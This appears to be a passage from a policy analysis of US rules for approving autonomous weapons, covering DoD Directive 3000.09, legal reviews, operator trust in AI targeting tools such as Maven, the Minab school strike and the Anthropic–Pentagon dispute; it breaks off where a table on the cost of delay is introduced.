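The United States has published its rules for one such review, the senior review of autonomous weapons, in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Department of Defense until September 3 to update the directive. Searches in early December found no published replacement, so the 2023 text is the latest known version, though the department may have issued a new one without publicizing it.

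### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each of two stages, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. Before formal development, which begins once early design work is complete, the three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

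The early approval mostly covers design and plans. For example, the officials check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. It is cheaper to refuse a weapon at this point than after the department has paid for it. Two of the three officials who later decide on fielding will also have already approved the weapon's development.

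The office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which Hegseth halved in 2025, oversees test standards. It also has a seat on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the three officials who sign. The director is not a signatory, so a tester who finds the evidence weak can warn the officials but can't veto the weapon. The group also includes lawyers, CDAO and the Joint Staff. All its members must be government employees or serving troops, so vendors can't join.

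The 2023 revision created this group and added a flow chart to help determine whether a program needs the review. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments could be right, since the revision could clarify the procedure without making the standard stricter.

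### The seven matters officials verify

Before a system is fielded, the three officials must verify seven matters. Some concern the system, some concern its users, and others concern how well the two fit together.

| What the officials verify | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war | Fit |
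| 2. Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use | System |
| 3. Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior | System |
| 4. Adequate training and doctrine exist, and operators and commanders use them to understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do | People |
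| 5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off | Fit |
| 6. Use of the AI will be consistent with the department's ethical principles and the 2022 Pathway | System and the organization behind it |
| 7. Lawyers have completed a review | System in its expected use |

None of the seven matters under review requires measuring operators' trust. Training comes closest, but a program could try to satisfy that requirement with a syllabus and attendance records. Clear controls are no substitute for measuring trust either, since operators may trust a screen just because it is easy to read.

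The omission is partly defensible, because trust scores don't measure whether operators' trust matches the system's reliability, and requiring them might tempt programs to push them up. The lack of evidence about reliance is more serious. The first matter requires a demonstration that people *can* exercise judgment, but not that they do so when the machine is wrong. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire but did not.

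The officials could ask for this evidence without changing the directive. Its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, and the second matter requires measures that minimize failures. Accepting a false target because the system is usually right seems to fit that definition. The officials could therefore ask a program for the results of staged failures, with separate counts of the wrong outputs that operators accepted and the right ones they rejected.

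The sixth matter has become harder to check, because the Pathway was still incomplete in April 2026 and the department has meanwhile changed what it means by responsible AI. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy specified that responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told reporters the 2021 tenets were a memorandum and not a department instruction. The tenets carry more weight than that for an autonomous weapon, because the Pathway builds on them and the directive makes consistency with the Pathway a condition of fielding.

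### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four classes of weapon don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, also only against equipment.
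- Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a device that stalls an engine by radio.

Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and the usual approvals for buying equipment. The department also requires a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt. The exemptions make some sense, because senior officials could not review every homing missile, and a base under missile attack cannot wait for an operator to select each target.

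Two of the exemptions from senior review depend on an operator who supervises the weapon, and the attacks that justify the exemption for bases and ships leave that operator very little time to act. Automatic air defense such as Patriot's seems to fall under this exemption. In 2003, supervision did not stop Patriot from shooting down two friendly aircraft. When a weapon skips senior review because an operator supervises it, someone else in the department needs evidence that the operator can catch mistakes in the time available.

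The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how operators use them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If they fire it into a crowded area, the same missile may select a different target. Just Security notes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. Their hardware may be no different from that of a weapon that needs approval from three senior officials.

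The directive makes regional and other combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that exempt weapons are used only in ways their exemptions allow. A commander who wants to use one in any other way needs specific approval. This works only if the unit knows what the exemption covers and has time to request approval.

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four officials who take part in the two approvals can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the approvals and the seven matters, but not the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and certify that operators have been trained. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. With a time limit, a unit under attack could still get a weapon quickly, but the hurried decision wouldn't be permanent.

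### Legal reviews and Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

A legal reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes needless suffering. The reviewer also asks whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answer depends very little on who will fire it, since the soldier distinguishes combatants from civilians. An autonomous weapon makes some of these distinctions itself, so the reviewer needs to know how often it makes them incorrectly.

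Suppose a weapon reliably distinguishes tanks from buses in open desert but not in towns. Under the words "some or all circumstances", the lawyer can find the weapon lawful in the desert but its expected use in towns unlawful. That finding is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and it protects people only if the crew is told about the limit.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and President Ronald Reagan decided in 1987 not to ask for the Senate's consent. Article 36 therefore doesn't bind the United States by treaty. American reviews rest on the Defense Department's own policy, which has required them since 1974, three years before the Protocol. Under the directive, the services must review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to acquire or modify, including those exempt from the senior review. Lawyers must check that each one complies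 with all applicable domestic and international law. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding.

The basis for the review requirement matters because the department could relax its own policy without consulting Congress or any other government. Doing so would not make an unlawful attack lawful, since customary law and the treaties the country has ratified would still apply to how it fights. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state needs to review its weapons to meet those obligations, whether or not it joined the Protocol. Article 36, which sets out the treaty duty, prescribes no procedure and doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions, so outsiders often can't tell how thorough a review was.

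### Can reviewers assume well-calibrated operators?

The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that a state should judge a weapon by the normal use it expects at the time of the review. This is reasonable, because soldiers can misuse any weapon, and no weapon could pass a review that had to rule out every misuse. Other offices are responsible for training, and three senior officials can't examine each operator.

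For AI, "normal use" has to mean what operators will actually do. If exercises show that tired crews accept nearly every target the software proposes, that is normal use, even if the manual requires them to check each one.

The assumption can also affect how much testing a program needs. Suppose reviewers will tolerate one wrongful engagement per 1,000 proposed targets, and an operator checks each target before the weapon fires. The directive gives no such figure, only the phrase "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. The table shows how good the system must be at different levels of human checking, and how many flawless trials would support the claim that it is that good with 95 percent confidence.

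| Share of wrong targets operators catch | Highest tolerable error rate for the system | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | About 1,500 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

A program can run 2,700 fewer trials if it assumes that operators are excellent at catching the system's errors, and a program that is late and over budget has a strong incentive to make that assumption. If the reviewers then approve a system that is wrong once in 100 times, and real operators catch only half of its errors, wrongful engagements will happen five times as often as the reviewers meant to allow.

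Reviewers can rely on operators to catch a weapon's errors if someone has measured their performance with that system, preferably in exercises where they didn't know errors were coming. Without that evidence, the cautious course is to judge the weapon as if nobody would catch its errors. That assumption is nearly true anyway for a weapon such as the Harpy, whose operator has to make every judgment before launch. For such a weapon, reviewers need to know whether operators decline to launch in conditions it can't handle.

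Reviewers could also write the assumption into the approval, for instance by allowing only crews that have passed a test under jamming to use the weapon. Such a condition would have some force because commanders have a duty to use these weapons in line with operator training.

### Provision G of the Political Declaration

In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that it revised that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Under provision G, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations. The training should enable them to make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

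This is broader than the directive. It includes people who approve the use of a system, so both the crew and a commander who orders a strike from another building should have the training. It also applies to military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the directive mostly leaves out. The phrase "automation bias" does not appear in the directive.

Provision G, however, covers only part of calibrated trust, because it doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. It also states the purpose of training but doesn't require evidence that the training achieves it. A state could comply by showing its officers a slide about automation bias, though the experiments with planted errors suggest that this would do little to reduce the bias.

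The declaration sets out what states "should" do, but it is not legally binding and creates no inspectors or penalties. A state that ignored provision G would break only a political promise. Such a promise can still be useful, for instance when one ally asks another how it trains against automation bias before agreeing to share targets. It would have more effect within a state if the officials who review a weapon had to ask the same question.

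### Memorandum 11 and the overdue update

Donald Trump ordered the update in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, where he also called for a review of the directive every year. The new text must account for rapidly changing AI capabilities, respect the chain of command, and agree with the memorandum's four policy aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

These aims could lead the drafters in different directions. The White House wants agencies to speed adoption by eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but for assurance it also wants rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. A revised directive could be harder to satisfy than the 2023 version if it applied this definition strictly,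 but it would be much easier if it treated the second signature or the staged exercises as unnecessary barriers.

All four assurance terms describe the system. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a weapon can offer even if its operators never use it. In the memorandum, trust means the public's trust in the military, and "full confidence" in AI tools refers to their availability when needed, not their accuracy.

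The timetable is also awkward. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which made them due on October 3, a month after the directive that would presumably rely on them. Yearly reviews of the directive are easier to justify, since the 2012 version stayed in place for more than a decade. They may still complicate multiyear programs, because a weapon could be approved for development under one version of the directive and reviewed under another before fielding.

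The department's public account of the current rule is unreliable. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive lets an autonomous weapon run without an operator once activated, and people may exercise the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" before launch. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, describes the same mistake. It quotes an Army colonel who said that policy required a human in the decision to engage, and calls him "simply wrong." Reviewers who shared this belief would rely on a human check that the weapon may not have.

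### The case for faster review

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is also dangerous. The memorandum says that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed adoption while competitors developed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. He said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment."

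If a review is slow, officials can also end up approving outdated software. If it takes a year and the vendor updates its software monthly, the version they approve will be a dozen updates old. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similar point about policy, telling NOTUS that a new policy on this technology may be outdated within six months.

The 2023 directive already reduces the burden somewhat by requiring a new review of a modified weapon only if the changes take it outside the earlier approval. But it sets no deadline for the three officials to decide. A deadline would shorten the time a file spends waiting without shortening the exercises that supply the evidence. If testing takes up only one month of a six-month review, most of the delay has nothing to do with safety, but if it takes up five, a much faster review is likely to mean weaker evidence.

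Other rules also cause some delays. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. An operator-supervised weapon defending a base against drones would probably be exempt from the senior review, so loosening that review would not get it fielded sooner.

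The number of weapons needing review may soon rise. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, and its founders aim for initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. According to Vincent, they plan to talk to Congress about giving the command powers to buy equipment and do other work normally left to the services. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for training operators and submitting weapons for review. It doesn't name the new command, so an update would need to assign these duties for weapons the command buys itself.

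Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point experiment, was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022. He told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about another revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliable weapons. He also said the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they may not notice a rare fault, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

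### Questions and bills in Congress

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum with six questions about the update, and asked for answers by June 26:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and from targets that decision-support software recommends?
2. Has the department assessed whether enemies want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
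3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy will manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the department's autonomous warfare group have its own?

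When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had received no answer, but the deadline had not yet passed.

In his argument about allies, Gallego raises a risk that a test report would miss. If an enemy tricked an American weapon into killing civilians near a base, the host government might close the base or its airspace. The enemy would gain more from that than from destroying the weapon, so it has a reason to look for the failures that random testing rarely finds. His first question also applies to the decision-support software that the senior review doesn't cover. None of his six questions is about how the department will know whether operators rely on these systems appropriately.

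The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished on June 10, would write the 2023 directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon could no longer drop the review by revising its own policy. The bill would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS.

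The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and was not trying to keep these weapons out of service. Its Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Much of the remaining language comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

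The draft requires the operational test office to make sure that these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after it already lost staff in 2025. The legal duty to test would achieve little if the office couldn't afford to send anyone to the trials.

Reports on the bill disagree about whether it explains "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Arms Control Association says it elaborates on the principle through its design requirements, which include supervision and manual control if the system fails. NOTUS says the text does not describe what such judgment would look like. None of the design requirements tests whether the operator catches a bad target. Congress could address this by requiring the officials who approve a weapon to see how its operators performed when the weapon was wrong.

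## Deciding whether to deploy: four combinations of trust and trustworthiness

Officials who know how often a system fails and how its operators respond must still decide whether to deploy it. The decision depends mainly on whether the system is trustworthy for the task and whether its operators trust it.

| | Trustworthy for this task | Not trustworthy for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Operators trust it | Field it and keep monitoring it | Withhold it, or restrict it to tasks it can do |
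| Operators don't trust it | Train them, show them the evidence or redesign the interface | Don't field it |

Hicks's phrase "trusted and trustworthy" describes the top left cell of the table. Fielding a system in that cell is the right decision, but monitoring has to continue because conditions change.

If operators distrust a trustworthy system, the remedy depends on the reason. Operators who have never seen the test results need to see them, preferably with a demonstration in the conditions that worry them. Operators who can't tell from the screen whether a sensor is working need a screen that shows this. Before trying either remedy, someone should ask whether the operators have noticed a fault that the testers missed. If they have, their distrust is warranted and the system needs repair.

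A system that operators trust but that is not trustworthy should stay out of service or be limited to tasks it can do reliably. Such limits help only if operators accept them. If a system is neither trusted nor trustworthy, persuading operators to trust it would only make it more dangerous.

The table treats trust and trustworthiness as yes or no, although both are matters of degree. A system can reasonably be called trustworthy if the unit does better with it than without it, at an error rate the reviewers accept. If nobody has tested the system for the task, it is safest to assume that it fails this standard. The comparison can also change when the software doesn't, because people who stop doing a job by hand get worse at it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defense bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of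 essential warfighter skills."

### Why misplaced trust is usually the worst case

In the earlier calibration example, operators who ignore the vehicle classifier in clear conditions lose 150 correct identifications per 1,000 vehicles, and those who accept all its outputs under jamming lose 200. These losses are fairly close, so their size doesn't explain why misplaced trust is worse.

The bigger difference is how long each mistake lasts. Operators who dislike a system complain and fill its logs with overrides, but when they trust a bad system, the program office sees the same heavy use and good survey scores it would see if the system worked. Suppose a unit judges 1,000 vehicles a month. If complaints end the first problem after one month and only an accident ends the second, after six months, the losses are 150 from the first and 1,200 from the second.

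Misplaced trust also harms people who never chose to depend on the system, such as the Tornado crew killed by a Patriot missile in 2003. But during a large missile attack, refusing to use a sound air-defense system may cause more deaths than trusting a mediocre one.

### How a system moves from one combination to another

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times quotes put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The current version may be much better, but the old figures show how a program can be fit for one job and unfit for another. At 60 percent, Maven could help an analyst choose which photographs to look at first, but it couldn't replace the analyst. An analyst who learned to trust it in clear summer weather might trust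 it too much in winter fog.

Enemies, like weather, can make a system perform worse. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian, told Air Force Times in an interview about drones that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Commanders can also move a system from one combination to another by changing a setting. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to review its suggestions were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders would accept. If a commander lowers the required confidence from 90 to 70 percent, the same program will produce more targets and more mistakes.

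Replacing part of a system can have the largest effect. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven gained Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, in late 2024. The Pentagon barred Anthropic in March 2026 and turned to other companies, including OpenAI. An officer's experience with Claude is poor evidence about another model, even if the screen looks the same. Officials should therefore reconsider whether to field a system after any change that calls for retesting its operators.

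### Should operators trust a certified system?

A service that has paid for thorough tests will want its operators to accept the results. Its argument might run as follows:

1. The responsible authority has certified that the system meets its requirements.
2. A system that meets its requirements is trustworthy.
3. Operators should trust a trustworthy system.
4. Therefore, operators should trust this system.

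The first premise is easy to check, although the certificate may be for an earlier version of the system. The second is the weakest, because the requirement may be too loose or may not cover the conditions in which the system will be used.

The third premise is true only for the task at hand, and only while the operator has no better information. An operator who sees that the video feed has frozen, for example, has information the certifying authority lacked when it signed. Continuing to trust the system at that point would be unwarranted, however good the tests were.

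If the certificate covers this version, task and setting, and the operators know what it covers, they should rely on the system unless they have a specific reason not to, such as knowing that the photograph it is using is ten years old. A vague dislike of the software should not outweigh the thousands of trials behind the certificate.

### Should operators define what is trustworthy?

Plummer (2025) takes the opposite view in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, argues that what counts as "trustworthy" depends on who defines it. Engineers would demand technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering, and might produce systems that are "elegant, secure… and brittle." Lawyers and compliance officers would demand explanations and a human in the loop, which in his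 view mostly ensures there is someone to blame. He wants operators' trust to be the deciding standard.

Plummer suggests measuring trustworthiness with four questions. Does the system work when communications are weak or interrupted? Does it reduce operators' mental load? Can they connect it to other command-post systems without an engineering degree? Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? He writes that a system that does badly on these questions isn't trustworthy, however many accreditations it has.

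His argument can be set out like this:

1. Operators stake their lives on a system and decide in the moment whether to use it.
2. People in that position are the best judges of whether it is trustworthy.
3. A system that operators won't use has no military value, whatever its accreditation.
4. Therefore, operators' judgment should define trustworthiness.

The first premise is true of many operators, but other people's lives also depend on the system. A pilot flying past an air-defense battery, for example, relies on the battery's software without seeing its screen.

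The third premise is largely right, and Plummer gives good examples, such as radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. But it only supports giving operators the power to reject a system. It doesn't follow that a system they accept is fit for use. The four questions have the same limitation, since none of them covers how often the system picks the wrong target.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what operators can observe:

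| What matters | Can operators learn it by using the system? |
|---|---|
| Whether it adds to their workload | Yes, within a few exercises |
| Whether it works with poor communications | Yes, if an exercise cuts the link |
| Whether it fails gracefully | Partly, because they see only the failures that happen |
| Whether it makes rare errors | Seldom |
| Whether it has a security flaw or an enemy has tampered with its data | No, unless an attack has visible effects |
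| Whether its background data are out of date | Only by checking a newer source |

An operator who reviews 100 outputs a day for a month sees 3,000 outputs. If the system is wrong once in 10,000 times, there is a 74 percent chance that the operator sees no errors and so can't distinguish it from a perfect system. A hundred operators would see 300,000 outputs and about 30 errors. Their combined experience could be valuable, but only if someone collects it and finds out which outputs were wrong.

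The conclusion has a deeper problem. Plummer writes that, if operators set the definition, "trustworthiness becomes measured by adoption and diffusion." Any widely used system would then be trustworthy by definition. The top right of the table, for systems that are trusted but not trustworthy, would be empty, and officials would have no reason to look for this combination, which is the most dangerous of the four.

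His practical proposals are more moderate. He wants Congress to require an operator trust assessment before AI systems enter production or use, weighed against other criteria such as cybersecurity and operational testing. He also wants units to have money and freedom to try systems in the field and tell vendors what is wrong. Both proposals would help, because operators could stop a system that fails when they use it, and testers could still block one with failures that operators can't see. His suggestion to advance programs on "demonstrated operator confidence" is riskier, since a vendor can raise confidence without reducing errors.

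### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and American officials have talked openly about Maven's part in it. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference on March 12. It combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack and with what weapons. Officers could do in one program what had previously taken eight or nine programs. With Claude, they could also generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists within minutes of a damage report.

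The scale of the strikes on Iran was unusual. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

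Kahn and colleagues report that about twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If twenty people were on duty at all times and handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. The real staff in the Iran war was probably larger, and many targets came from lists prepared earlier. Still, a force that uses faster software to reduce staff has fewer hours available for checking.

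The public record on checking is mostly general. The Defense Department told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Neither statement describes how Maven's users trained, whether anyone tested them with wrong recommendations, or how long they spent on each target.

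### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Just Security reported that a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was old data. The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guards naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled it a military target.

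In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database. If nobody re-examined the building, the later validations added no evidence that the label was correct.

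Other details come only from unnamed sources. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that some of them told CNN senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. Both accounts could be true if the commanders saw warnings that the reviewers did not.

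Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but he also says that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated list that had lacked adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) uses the available evidence to examine the separate question of whether the strike broke the law of war.

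According to CNN's sources, the commanders in the Minab case dismissed a correct warning on the Maven platform because they were in a hurry. If that is right, Minab is a poor example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, although many commentators treat it as one. Better-calibrated trust in Maven might not have stopped the commanders.

Maven therefore belongs in different parts of the table for different tasks. It seems to have been good at combining data and planning strikes quickly, and officials trusted it to do so. It was not a trustworthy guide to whether a building was still military, given the records it had, so the table recommends restricting its use for that task. The software could hold any target with an old record until a named person had confirmed the target against current imagery. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic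 cross-checks with public services such as Google Maps. These could find more mistakes, but another alert that a commander could skip would not have helped in Minab.

There is no public count of how many other targets were wrong. An error rate of only 1 in 1,000 would mean about 13 mistaken targets among the 13,000. The White House said every target was legitimate, while news media documented damage to civilian facilities.

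### The people who check and the reviews that follow

Trustworthiness also depends on the organization using the software, and the Pentagon had weakened its ability to locate civilians. In 2025 it ended a program that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. The administration also broadened the categories of targets and allowed lower-ranking officers to authorize lethal force. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

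Monitoring should have been easier after the strike, because the location and time of the error were known. Analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They also said only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Investigators submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by early July.

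Officers who were still choosing targets needed to know at once which records had failed and why, even though secrecy may help keep an investigation fair. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing all use of Maven during a war would seriously disrupt operations. Pausing its use only for fixed targets with old records would disrupt them far less and would address the known fault.

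*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military introduced AI, but this doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since the pace of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. On January 9, he also told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion:

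| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that Claude presents a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

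The last two steps came during the first week of the Iran war, in which the military was using Claude.

The dispute is partly about the model's reliability. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had a different reliability concern, arguing that the company's restrictions might compromise operations. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly."

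Both concerns could be valid, since a model might choose the wrong target and might also stop working when troops need it. A certificate for an autonomous weapon would need measured rates for both kinds of failure, which the concerns alone don't provide.

Anthropic's position is consistent with the table, because a model can be fit to rank targets for people to review but unfit to attack without them. A vendor's warning about its own product deserves more attention than its praise. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, so it had a strong commercial reason to call its model ready. But a company may also refuse to protect its principles or reputation, and Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of ideological posturing. Reviewers should ask for the company's failure data and run their own tests before accepting either account.

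Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, so making a model more reliable would not answer its objection.

The other question is who may decide. The case for the Pentagon is that Congress, the courts and the chain of command already determine what a military may lawfully do. An unelected private company would gain a veto over operations if its terms could rule out lawful uses. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work, without having to check a contract during a battle.

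The case for Anthropic is that a company may decide what to sell and for what purpose. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else, and it did not need to label an American company a supply chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's warning that other firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

The courts have split on this second question. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two parallel designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth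 had made under a 2018 procurement law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse expected the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

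No court ruling will make Claude or its replacements more accurate, and a use can be lawful in principle but beyond a model's ability. If vendors can no longer rule out uses they think their models can't handle, the Pentagon has to catch every such case through its own tests and its senior review of autonomous weapons.

### The cost of delay and the cost of early fielding

The Pentagon has a serious case for deploying quickly. While a trustworthy system sits unused, troops may die using the older method. Plummer warns that adversaries who accept more risk will seize the initiative, and Hegseth also considers delay the greater danger.

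The strength of this case depends on how likely the system is to be good. Suppose a good system would save four lives a month, a bad one would cost ten, and a three-month test would reliably show which it is. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over a year:

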